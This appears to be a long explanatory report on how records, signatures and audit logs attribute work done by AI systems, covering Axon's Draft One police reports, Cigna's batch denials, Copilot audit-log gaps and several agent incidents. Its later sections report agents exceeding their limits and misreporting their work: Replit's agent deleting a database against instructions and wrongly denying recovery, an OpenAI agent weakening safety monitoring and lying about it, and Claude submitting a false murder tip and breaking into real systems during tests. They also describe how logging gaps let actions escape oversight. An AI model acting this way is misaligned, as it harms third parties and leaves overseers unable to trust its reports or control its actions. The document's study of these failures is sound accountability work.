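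The case for naming the agent as author is that the author field should record who wrote the code. Doing so also makes agents' work easy to find and tells reviewers from the start that the person named beside the agent may not have read every line. Naming the human first reflects who chose the task and who can answer questions about it. It also suits release notes, whose readers want to know whom to thank or contact. But the agent's name can easily disappear once it depends on an optional trailer, as the Lean project shows.

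Naming only the agent causes the opposite problem. In one of the student projects, Codex was both author and committer of all ten commits, with no co-author. The repository therefore doesn't show which student directed it, just as logs from a shared service account don't show which person used it.

The students disagreed about authorship. One compared the AI to a bricklayer and their own role to the engineer's. Another said that authorship belonged to whoever had the idea, and a third would feel that the code was theirs only if they had written all of it. In Pinto and colleagues' survey, students credited themselves with a median of half the ideas but a fifth of the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, although 52% felt responsible for its defects. A single author field can't show separately who had the idea, who wrote the code and who takes responsibility for it.

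The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, records responsibility for code separately from AI assistance. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The human who submits the code must review it and take full responsibility for it. The guidance permits AI-written code and asks contributors to name the agent and model version in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

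This arrangement labels the person and the tool separately, but it still depends on contributors to declare the tool. If Ben leaves out "Assisted-by" and signs off as usual, his commit will look the same as one he wrote by hand.

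## What does a human signature or approval in the record prove?

The sign-off line on a Linux kernel patch makes a named person answerable for code that an AI may have written. Police reports, insurance letters and approval prompts in agent software use people's names in a similar way. A signature or click is good evidence that someone accepted a result, but much weaker evidence of who produced it or how closely the signer checked it.

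### From body camera to police report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. In the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), the state's public defenders argue that prosecutors usually rely on police reports almost entirely when they file a case. Public defenders have an interest in saying so, but who wrote a report would matter even if prosecutors relied on it less than that.

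Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process for a department that keeps its reports in another company's records system.

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads its audio, and Axon's software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether anyone was arrested. The officer can also dictate or type extra details.
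3. The AI turns the transcript and the extra details into a narrative. Where the audio lacks something, it leaves a bracketed "[INSERT]" note.
4. The officer moves the draft into an editor, fills the gaps and corrects mistakes.
5. The officer types their name under an acknowledgement and copies the text.
6. The officer pastes the text into the department's records system and closes the browser tab. The working copy disappears. Until Axon offered an option to keep it, the AI's original draft disappeared too.

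In the standard acknowledgement, the officer declares that Draft One generated the report, that they reviewed it "in detail" and made any necessary edits, and that it matches their recollection. The officer also agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed. Agencies can change this wording. The software can confirm that someone typed a name in the box, but not that anyone reviewed the report in detail.

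Officers can copy some of the AI's text into a report without signing anything. They can copy up to 250 characters at a time, and the software asks them to sign only after they have copied half the draft. With a 2,500-character draft, an officer could copy five 250-character passages before signing.

Axon offers two optional checks on whether officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network turned out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This should catch an officer who reads nothing, but one who skims can spot the absurd sentences and still miss a wrong street name or a misheard threat.

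The other check requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Axon counts deleting or moving words as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by deleting a paragraph without reading it. An officer who checked every line of an accurate draft and changed nothing would not meet the requirement.

A signer may also be unable to check what they are signing for. When an agency creates a new role in Axon's system, the default setting lets people in that role use transcripts but not play the recordings. If they also have permission to use Draft One, they could generate and sign for a narrative without being able to compare it with the footage in that system.

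### What the logs held in 2025

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One. The investigation drew on Axon's manuals and on police reports, emails, policies and software settings that EFF obtained through public records requests. EFF opposes using AI to write police reports, but much of its evidence came from Axon and the police themselves.

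The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, as well as changes to Draft One's settings. They did not include the draft or the officer's edits, so the entries would have been the same whether the officer rewrote the draft carefully or left it untouched. EFF gives the example of a report stating that "the subject made a threatening gesture". The officer might have seen the gesture and added it, or the AI might have inferred it from the audio, and a reader could not tell which from the logs.

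Some departments could not list the reports that Draft One had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not create such a list because the reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. Its reports had to carry a disclosure at the bottom, so an employee searched for the words "draft one", which was more useful for finding the reports than the audit log was.

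Axon had better information about Draft One reports than its customers did. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, an Axon representative first told the department it would have to search each user's audit trail. Axon then said it tracked these reports internally, and exported the data.

In a newsletter from the third quarter of 2025, Axon (2025) announced that agencies could now run usage reports themselves, and the 2026 guide explains how to produce one for all users. The logs also include the incident type and charge level that an officer entered, so a supervisor can see if the software blocked a draft report on, say, a felony and the officer then entered a lesser charge to get a draft. These changes make it easier to find out who used Draft One and when, but they don't show who wrote which sentence.

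### Why Axon discarded the drafts

At a public discussion quoted by EFF, an Axon product manager confirmed that the company deliberately didn't store original drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors could have to hand a stored draft over to the defence. According to Axon's user guide, the reason is instead to keep copies of reports from building up outside the department's own records system. Both reasons may be sincere, but the first amounts to not keeping evidence because someone might ask for it.

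Another Axon executive compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that officers who edit an AI draft shouldn't have to save every version because officers who type their own reports don't have to. EFF replies that a typed report comes from one person's thinking, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system with the officer's changes. It argues that the system's text and the officer's changes could count as two records.

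EFF has the better argument about the first draft. When an officer rewrites their own sentence, both versions are the officer's account, but the AI's draft comes from a system that wasn't at the scene and worked from a transcript. The comparison with a word processor is stronger for later versions, because those are ordinary revisions by an officer.

Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes a company project that compares each AI draft with the report the officer submitted. A language model summarises what the officer added, corrected or deleted and removes personal details, and Axon can keep the summaries for up to seven years. Agencies could withdraw from the project. It is unclear how this worked for drafts that disappeared when the browser tab closed, but Axon could study officers' edits in at least some cases while, by EFF's account, a police chief had no record of them.

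### California's first-draft rule

In October 2025 California's governor signed SB 524, which added *Penal Code section 13663* and took effect in January 2026. The law applies to systems that write police narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The bill's author wanted police to keep the time savings while meeting higher standards of transparency, according to the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. Each of the law's main requirements concerns a different question about a report.

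| Requirement | What a reader can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that AI wrote all or part of the report, with the name of each program | That an AI contributed | Which parts it wrote |
| The officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true | Who vouches for the report | How closely they checked it |
| The AI's first draft, kept for as long as the report | Which words changed after the AI wrote them | Who changed them, and why |
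| An audit trail of who used the AI and which recordings it used | Who asked for the draft, and from what footage | What else the officer told the AI |

The public defenders' letter in the legislative analysis describes an audit trail that would also identify anyone who changed the report. The enacted law does not require this identification. If a supervisor rewrites a paragraph before the report becomes final, comparing the two versions will show the change but not who made it.

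A less obvious gap is that Axon doesn't store the extra details an officer types before generating the draft, although its log shows that the officer added something. If an officer types "he raised his fist," the AI will work this into its narrative. Someone who later compares the first draft with the final report will find the raised fist in both and may conclude that the AI invented it. The recording could help if anyone mentioned the gesture aloud or the camera caught it.

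Under the law, only the signed report is the officer's statement, not the AI draft. This protects officers from having to defend sentences they never accepted. By signing, the officer adopts the whole text, including anything the AI wrote.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It argued that a disclosure on every page would make reports look unreliable even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar, and that defence lawyers would exploit this. It also feared that officers who made honest mistakes in recording their use of AI could be accused of falsifying reports. The definition in the enacted law resolves much of the grammar objection, since a spell-checker doesn't draft a narrative from a recording. The worry about stigma is harder to dismiss, because the required sentence is the same whether the officer rewrote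 the report completely or barely touched it, and readers may discount both kinds of report. A careful officer can use the retained first draft to show how much they changed.

### How Axon and the police have responded

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One as it existed could not meet the first-draft rule. Departments would have to get a new version from Axon, save the drafts themselves, or stop using the product.

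Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to retain original drafts. Its March 2026 guide explains the settings, but still in the future tense. The option is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first. It saves the text as the officer saw it before editing, but not the edited versions. New log entries record when someone downloads or deletes a saved draft.

A department can therefore have a compliant product and still break the law by leaving the option off. It could also turn the option on but lose drafts too early, because one setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it, while California requires agencies to keep the draft as long as the report. Axon warns agencies not to use that setting if they keep reports longer than recordings. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case also deletes the whole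 original draft unless someone has saved a copy.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has added the new duties to its manual. Its policy *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers the disclosure, the signature, the first draft and the audit trail. A policy like this shows what deputies are supposed to do, but not whether the drafts exist or can be retrieved. KVPR (2025) reported that the police in Fresno and East Palo Alto were among the first in California to adopt Draft One. Their older cases may therefore include reports whose first drafts disappeared before the law took effect.

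Other departments are still deciding whether to use the software. *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (Daily Press, October 2026) described interest from short-staffed departments and cited Axon's claim that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report. EFF found mixed evidence of time savings. Officers also save less time the longer they spend checking drafts, which gives a short-staffed department a reason to accept quick reviews.

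### Insurance denials signed in batches

People can sign decisions without checking them even when no advanced AI is involved. In 2021 a doctor in Maryland, Nick van Terheyden, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter bore the signature of one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors employed to review claims.

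In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna had produced such letters. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the test or treatment acceptable. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

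According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total across all the doctors. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. An outside reviewer later judged van Terheyden's test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One successful appeal doesn't show how often the system was wrong, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

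The letter did not show whether the decision had taken one second or an hour. The evidence about speed came from other records, including monthly scorecards on which Cigna counted the PxDx cases each director had handled.

Cigna disputes this account. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of covered services, and that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Healthcare Dive reports that the company has said the system doesn't use AI to review claims.

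The two sides disagree about whether the directors looked at each claim. They may be closer on whether the directors read the patient's medical records, since Cigna's description of the review doesn't include that step. Much of the dispute is then about what a medical review has to involve. A doctor could quickly check a diagnosis code against a policy, though hardly in a fifth of a second, but the code and policy may not be enough to judge what a particular patient needed.

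The patients suing Cigna in California argue that state law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care was medically necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits at the end of March 2025 but let part of the case continue. The surviving claims allege that Cigna failed in its duties to plan members under federal benefits law and broke California's unfair competition law.

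By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask in late October for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and that the last written argument on the request be due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. The central factual question, what the doctors did before they signed, was still unresolved.

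### Drafts sent under a clinician's name

Health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it under their own name. Other software drafts the medical note from the audio of an appointment, and the clinician signs it. In both cases the clinician's signature may be the only visible indication of who wrote the text.

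Biro, Handley and colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors answered messages in a simulated system, with errors planted in four of the AI drafts. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

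The study was small and involved no real patients, so it can't establish how often such errors reach patients in practice. But the researchers knew which drafts were wrong, so they could measure checking directly. A hospital can't do that just by counting the drafts its doctors send unedited, because a doctor may rightly leave a good draft alone.

A doctor's review can also remove the disclaimer that tells a patient AI wrote a message. California requires this disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI, but waives it if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The exemption makes sense if the review is real, but if the doctor only clicked "send", the patient gets an unchecked AI message with no disclaimer.

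### What a high approval rate can show

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than medical software does. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs many commands or edits files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these prompts, and warned that people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention. The company published the figure while introducing a feature that lets a classifier, a model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe, make many of these decisions instead. It had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval, although the weakness may well be real.

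We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users were paying attention. Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 requests from an agent, 20 of which would do harm, and both approve 93%. The careful user refuses all 20 harmful requests, plus 50 harmless ones that would waste time. The inattentive user refuses 70 requests at random and, on average, stops one or two of the harmful ones.

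A high approval rate does limit how much the prompts can have prevented. At 93%, users refused at most seven requests in every hundred, so if ten in every hundred were harmful, users approved at least three of those. An approval rate can't measure safety unless testers know independently which requests were harmful. They could get that knowledge by planting bad requests among the ordinary ones, much as Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafts.

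An approval rate also leaves out every action that never led to a prompt. Users can approve certain commands in advance or let the agent run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. An approval field would show less human involvement in their sessions, although they may have been supervising just as well.

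An approval also applies only to what the approver could see. A user who approves a command to run a test script may not have read the script. Alice's supervisor approved the final email, perhaps without knowing that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft. In both cases the record of approval is accurate, but the person may have agreed to much less than a later reader would assume.

### Who gets the blame

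*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes one danger of relying on a human name in the record. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice disrupted the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

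How well the idea fits depends on what the signer could have done. It fits Cigna's medical directors fairly well if ProPublica's account is right. By that account, the company designed the list of acceptable treatments, sent the denials in bulk and measured how many each doctor cleared. The doctors could still have refused to sign, so they weren't blameless, but a letter in one doctor's name directs a patient's anger towards the person who had the least say in the system's design. A police officer has more control over a Draft One report, because the officer was usually at the scene and can rewrite any sentence. It is fairer to hold the officer responsible for an error if the department allows enough time to find it.

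A signer can also blame the AI. EFF imagines an officer whose testimony in court contradicts the written report. Asked about the contradiction, the officer could say, "the AI wrote that." Without the AI's original draft, a defence lawyer would struggle to prove otherwise. An honest officer who had missed an AI error would have just as much trouble proving that the AI wrote it.

A saved first draft can help show how an error got into a report. Suppose a police report quotes a threat that nobody makes on the recording. If the threat appears in the AI's first draft, the officer probably failed to catch the AI's mistake, although the officer might have supplied the quotation in extra details given to the AI. If it appears only in the final report, someone added it after the AI had finished. The officer's signature would be the same in both cases, even though the first suggests carelessness and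 the second raises the possibility of a lie.

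## When is the log itself incomplete or false?

Alice's log line and Axon's early audit trail left things out because nobody had designed them to hold more. Other records lack entries they were supposed to contain, or contain false statements. A reader who knows a log's format can allow for a missing field, but not for these errors.

### A file read without a trace

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own documents and email. According to Microsoft, every interaction automatically produces an audit record of the user, the time and place, and the files Copilot opened to write its answer.

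On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened one. He was testing a new Pistachio feature that depended on the log. He then discovered that a user could cause the omission deliberately by wording the request in a certain way. His account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a rival firm.

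When Microsoft's logging worked, it was better than the log in Alice's company because it recorded a Copilot interaction as a separate kind of event and did not make it look as if the user had opened the file directly. Korman thinks this is the right design. When the logging failed, the record left out the file that Copilot had accessed.

Korman writes that the log was empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. If the events survive without file names, an investigator can still list them, though the list will also include many innocent Copilot chats that involved no file. If there are no events, the investigator has no log entries to start from.

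Korman concludes that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has a wrong audit log, which goes further than his evidence. He found the omission by accident, so other people may well have triggered it too, but he has no count of how often it happened. The headline of heise's *AI assistant* also overstates the problem by describing Copilot as "falsifying" access logs. "Incomplete" is more accurate, because nothing in either account suggests that anyone at Microsoft meant to hide these accesses.

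### What Microsoft told its customers

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft had not yet told him it was working on a fix. On 2 August it told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had already described the same logging errors in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise, though Korman learned this only later. The errors had therefore probably existed for a year or more.

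On 14 August Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. The reasons he quotes are for not issuing a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft first said it issues these numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman objected that Microsoft's published policy was different. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which put it below the threshold. Korman accepts that the second reason fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. He reports no reason for not telling customers in some other way.

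Microsoft's first reason makes sense for most flaws, because customers have nothing to install once the company has fixed its own cloud service. But when the flaw is in a log, customers need to stop relying on part of the old log. A hospital that uses the log to show who opened patients' files can't make that correction unless someone tells it that the log was wrong and for how long.

The repair seems to have worked. On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros published a test using the kind of request that had caused trouble, and the new audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. The same article relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that fuller records could expose more files in a lawsuit, because the other side may demand any file the log shows Copilot opened, even briefly. Axon's product manager gave much the same reason for not storing police drafts.

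### Why a repair leaves old gaps open

Software writes a log entry from information it holds only briefly, such as who made the request and which files it opened. If it doesn't write the entry then, that information is usually lost. Updating the software changes only the entries it writes afterward. Someone could try to add the missing entries later, but they would have to reconstruct them from other evidence, so the result would no longer be a routine automatic record.

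Suppose a salesman left Alice's company for a competitor in June 2025, and the company wants to know whether he took the customer list. It searches the audit log and finds no record of him opening the file. Before Korman's discovery, the company's lawyers might have offered the missing entry in court as evidence that he hadn't opened it. Now the missing entry proves very little, because he could have asked Copilot for the contents without leaving an entry.

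The same search would be more reliable for a salesman who left that October, after the fix on 17 August. Nothing in the log marks the change, so someone at the company has to record the date of the fix and keep that note with the log for as long as anyone might rely on it. The start of the gap is harder to date, as Bargury's talk shows only that it existed by August 2024.

### A log that missed its own switch

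Sometimes the repair doesn't hold. Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building agents, and Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative changes that it logs by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes what happened when researchers checked that list. They built a test agent, made changes to it, waited a day for slow entries to arrive, and searched the log. Four kinds of change had left no entry:

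- removing the requirement for users to log in
- changing the settings for a separate log that includes the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version of it

The first two are the most serious because they affect other records. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log and published the result, and none of these changes would have been logged. An outsider could then have questioned the agent and extracted company data. The conversation wouldn't have appeared in the agent's conversation log, which was off, or in the ordinary record of Copilot interactions, which requires a logged-in user. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and does not report a case of it.

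Datadog told Microsoft about the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important", as it had rated Korman's, and by mid-October Datadog had confirmed that all four events were appearing. When Datadog tested again in November, the entries for login requirements and conversation logging appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault, and Datadog published its findings with the problem still unresolved.

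Datadog sells security monitoring, including alerts for these events, so it benefits when customers worry about them. But a company can easily copy its method by performing a few known actions on a test agent and checking which ones reach the log. It would need to repeat the test periodically, since a single check in October would have found nothing wrong.

Datadog's original report also included a fifth event. Microsoft replied that its software was logging this event as intended, and changed the documentation to match. That may have been the right correction, but it means customers who check a log against the documentation are relying on a list that can change.

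Datadog suggests looking for other traces from the weeks before the fix, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio. These can show who was using the product, but not whether that person removed a login requirement.

### When the agent writes the record

Agents often finish a task by summarising what they did, and people paste these summaries into tickets and case files, so the agent's own account becomes the official one. In the version of Alice's case where the agent falsely notes that it phoned the customer, its software may hold a complete list of its tool calls that includes no phone call, but anyone who opens the case file sees only the note.

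A language model writes a summary the way it writes anything else, by producing likely text from the material it has been given. It can use the facts in a log only if the log is part of that material, and even then it can get them wrong. Most of a summary may be accurate, but nothing in the process ensures that it matches the tool calls. When an agent explains why it did something, there is no tool call to check the explanation against.

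An agent's account of its own actions can be partly right and partly wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent admitted this and said that it had panicked. It also told him that he could not get the data back, but he tried the rollback function anyway and it worked. He could see the deletion for himself, but the agent was wrong about the recovery, which was what he most needed to know. If he had relied on its account, he might have given up on the data.

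In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Anthropic has published case studies of agent failures that include altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that agents can produce false records, but not how often they do, so a company can't use them to estimate what share of its own agents' summaries to doubt.

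Neely (2026), a consultant on AI governance, argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent's confident explanation is worth very little in a dispute, and that companies should keep evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Neely's example is a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent had permission to issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, but a separate control stopped one for $40, and would have done so whatever the agent believed or later wrote about the refund.

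Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings or drafts summaries, and that stricter records are necessary only when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. The distinction is reasonable, but a task can start in the first group and end in the second. Alice asked for a reply to a complaint, which sounds like drafting, but the agent promised a refund. If the company had decided how much to record based on the wording of her request, it would have kept too little.

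### Two explanations of an Amazon outage

People write false or partial accounts too, especially after something has gone wrong. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving Amazon's own AI coding tools. The longer one, in December 2025, lasted about 13 hours. Engineers had let a tool called Kiro make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment.

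Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region. It denied that the second incident had affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December outage disagree less than they seem to. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and it may have been able to do so only because someone had set the permissions wrongly. Calling the outage "user error" or "AI error" treats one contributing factor as the whole cause. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion. Its comparison with other tools is weaker, because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that instruction into it, while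 Kiro, by the newspaper's account, chose the deletion itself.

Amazon had an interest in its version, since it sells Kiro to other companies. The newspaper's sources may have had interests too, which readers can't judge without knowing who the sources were. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see what the engineer asked for, whose credentials Kiro used, what it proposed and whether anyone approved the proposal. Amazon would be the one to hold those records. If Kiro used an engineer's credentials, as coding agents often do, the log of the deletion might show only the engineer's name, and "user error" would seem to follow from it.

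### A false witness in Philadelphia

Unlike Amazon, which knew its own tool was involved, the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI system had written to them. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, they received what appeared to be a tip from a person about an unsolved murder, submitted through the department's website. The writer said they recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the case page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

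Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, though it had witnessed nothing. Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". These instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

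The police and Anthropic each held half of the story, and it took them until October to put the halves together.

| Date in 2026 | What the police had | What Anthropic had |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The tip, in the website's records, and a notification email in a spam folder | A log of the test, which nobody had reviewed |
| 28 September | No change | Staff find the tip in the log and stop the test |
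| 7 October | Anthropic tells the department | |
| 8 October | Officers meet Anthropic, then find the tip | |
| 9 October | The department issues a statement | The company publishes its report |

The department therefore went 81 days without knowing about the tip. Anthropic found it after 72 days and told the police nine days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that the company stopped the test on the day it found the tip but waited to tell the police. Anthropic says it told them as soon as it had finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

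Nothing in the police record indicated the source of the tip. The writer had asked for a call but left the name and contact fields blank. A detective might have found that odd, but a nervous or careless witness could do the same. Tip forms accept blank names because some witnesses are afraid to give theirs. If the department required proof of identity, it would keep out some AI systems and probably some real witnesses too.

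Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task. The department objects that the tip presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing. Both descriptions can be right, because the evidence that this was only an exercise was in Anthropic's log, while the police system received a first-person sighting attached to a real case.

The tip did little damage, as far as anyone knows. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the police found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that it had gone no further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Novaknown credits the spam filter, and nothing at Anthropic caught the tip in time. Department staff also vet tips before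 detectives see them, but if the filter had missed this one, they would have had to judge a short, plausible, anonymous sighting with no sign that a program had written it.

Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, while the tip to the police was still unread. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

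Anthropic's report names none of the organisations involved. The company says the organisations asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but they leave the public record incomplete. Someone who runs a website and finds a strange form submission from last summer can't use the report to check whether Claude sent it, and has to rely on Anthropic to get in touch.

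### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic's log of the Philadelphia test contained enough to identify the model, the text and the date, but the company took ten weeks to find the tip because it had not checked the log. It had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving tasks it thought less risky, such as the one with random web pages, until last.

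An earlier part of that review shows how accurate logs can lead to an incomplete account. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which the company had given to AI agents to save time, missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. As far as the company's account shows, the logs of that incident were complete, but the company's public count of incidents was one too low for more than a month.

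The transcripts also contained a false statement about the tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A reviewer who trusted the instructions would have mistaken a real break-in for an exercise. The reviewer would have had to check the addresses Claude contacted to tell the difference.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those in a second pass and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided. But about 98% of the transcripts never reached the second pass, so the result depends on how well the first pass detected internet access.

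## Can the missing chain be worked out afterwards?

Anthropic could search for past incidents because its transcripts held whole test runs. Most investigators have less, often a few logs from different systems that share no identifier. Suppose the customer whose order appeared in the blocked draft asks Alice's company who opened that order. The order database has an entry for 10:33 under Alice's name. But suppose Alice had two agents running that morning, one answering the complaint and the other issuing a credit note, and was also using the database herself. The investigator has to work out which of the three opened the order.

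### Matching names, times and sessions

An investigator can start by collecting the entries under "alice" from around the right time. A window of one minute either side of 10:33 would miss later steps in the same task, such as the email at 10:42. Ten minutes either side would include the email, but also the credit note and Alice's own work. When tasks overlap, no time window can separate them.

Session and token numbers are more precise. Microsoft advises investigators to find the user in its sign-in log and then search the audit logs of its other services for the same numbers. Logs for its email, chat and file-storage services now include a shared token number. Before this was added, according to Microsoft, security teams relied on complex joins between tables, "often with limited accuracy". Microsoft gives the example of an intruder who stole a user's credentials and started a new session.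 A session number works well in that case because the intruder did everything in the new session.

Mishra and Sharad, however, expect session numbers to fail for agents in general. Sub-agents running in different software produce separate sessions, and a retry can open a new session for the same piece of work. A plain session number also doesn't show that one session began on behalf of another.

A shared identifier can still connect records that nobody thought to compare. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A few credentials linked the intrusion to OpenAI, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation,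 and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

### Following a trace

Engineers have a more systematic method, called distributed tracing, for software they run themselves. The first service to receive a request gives it a trace number. Each later service passes the number on and records which step called it, so an investigator can follow the request from one service to the next.

This breaks if any service fails to pass on the trace number. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such break in 673 of the 1,133 services it studied behind a large short-video platform. Typically, a service queues a job for another program and includes the job's data but not its trace number. The work still gets done, so ordinary tests pass, but the record shows the next call as the start of a new request, unconnected to the one that caused it.

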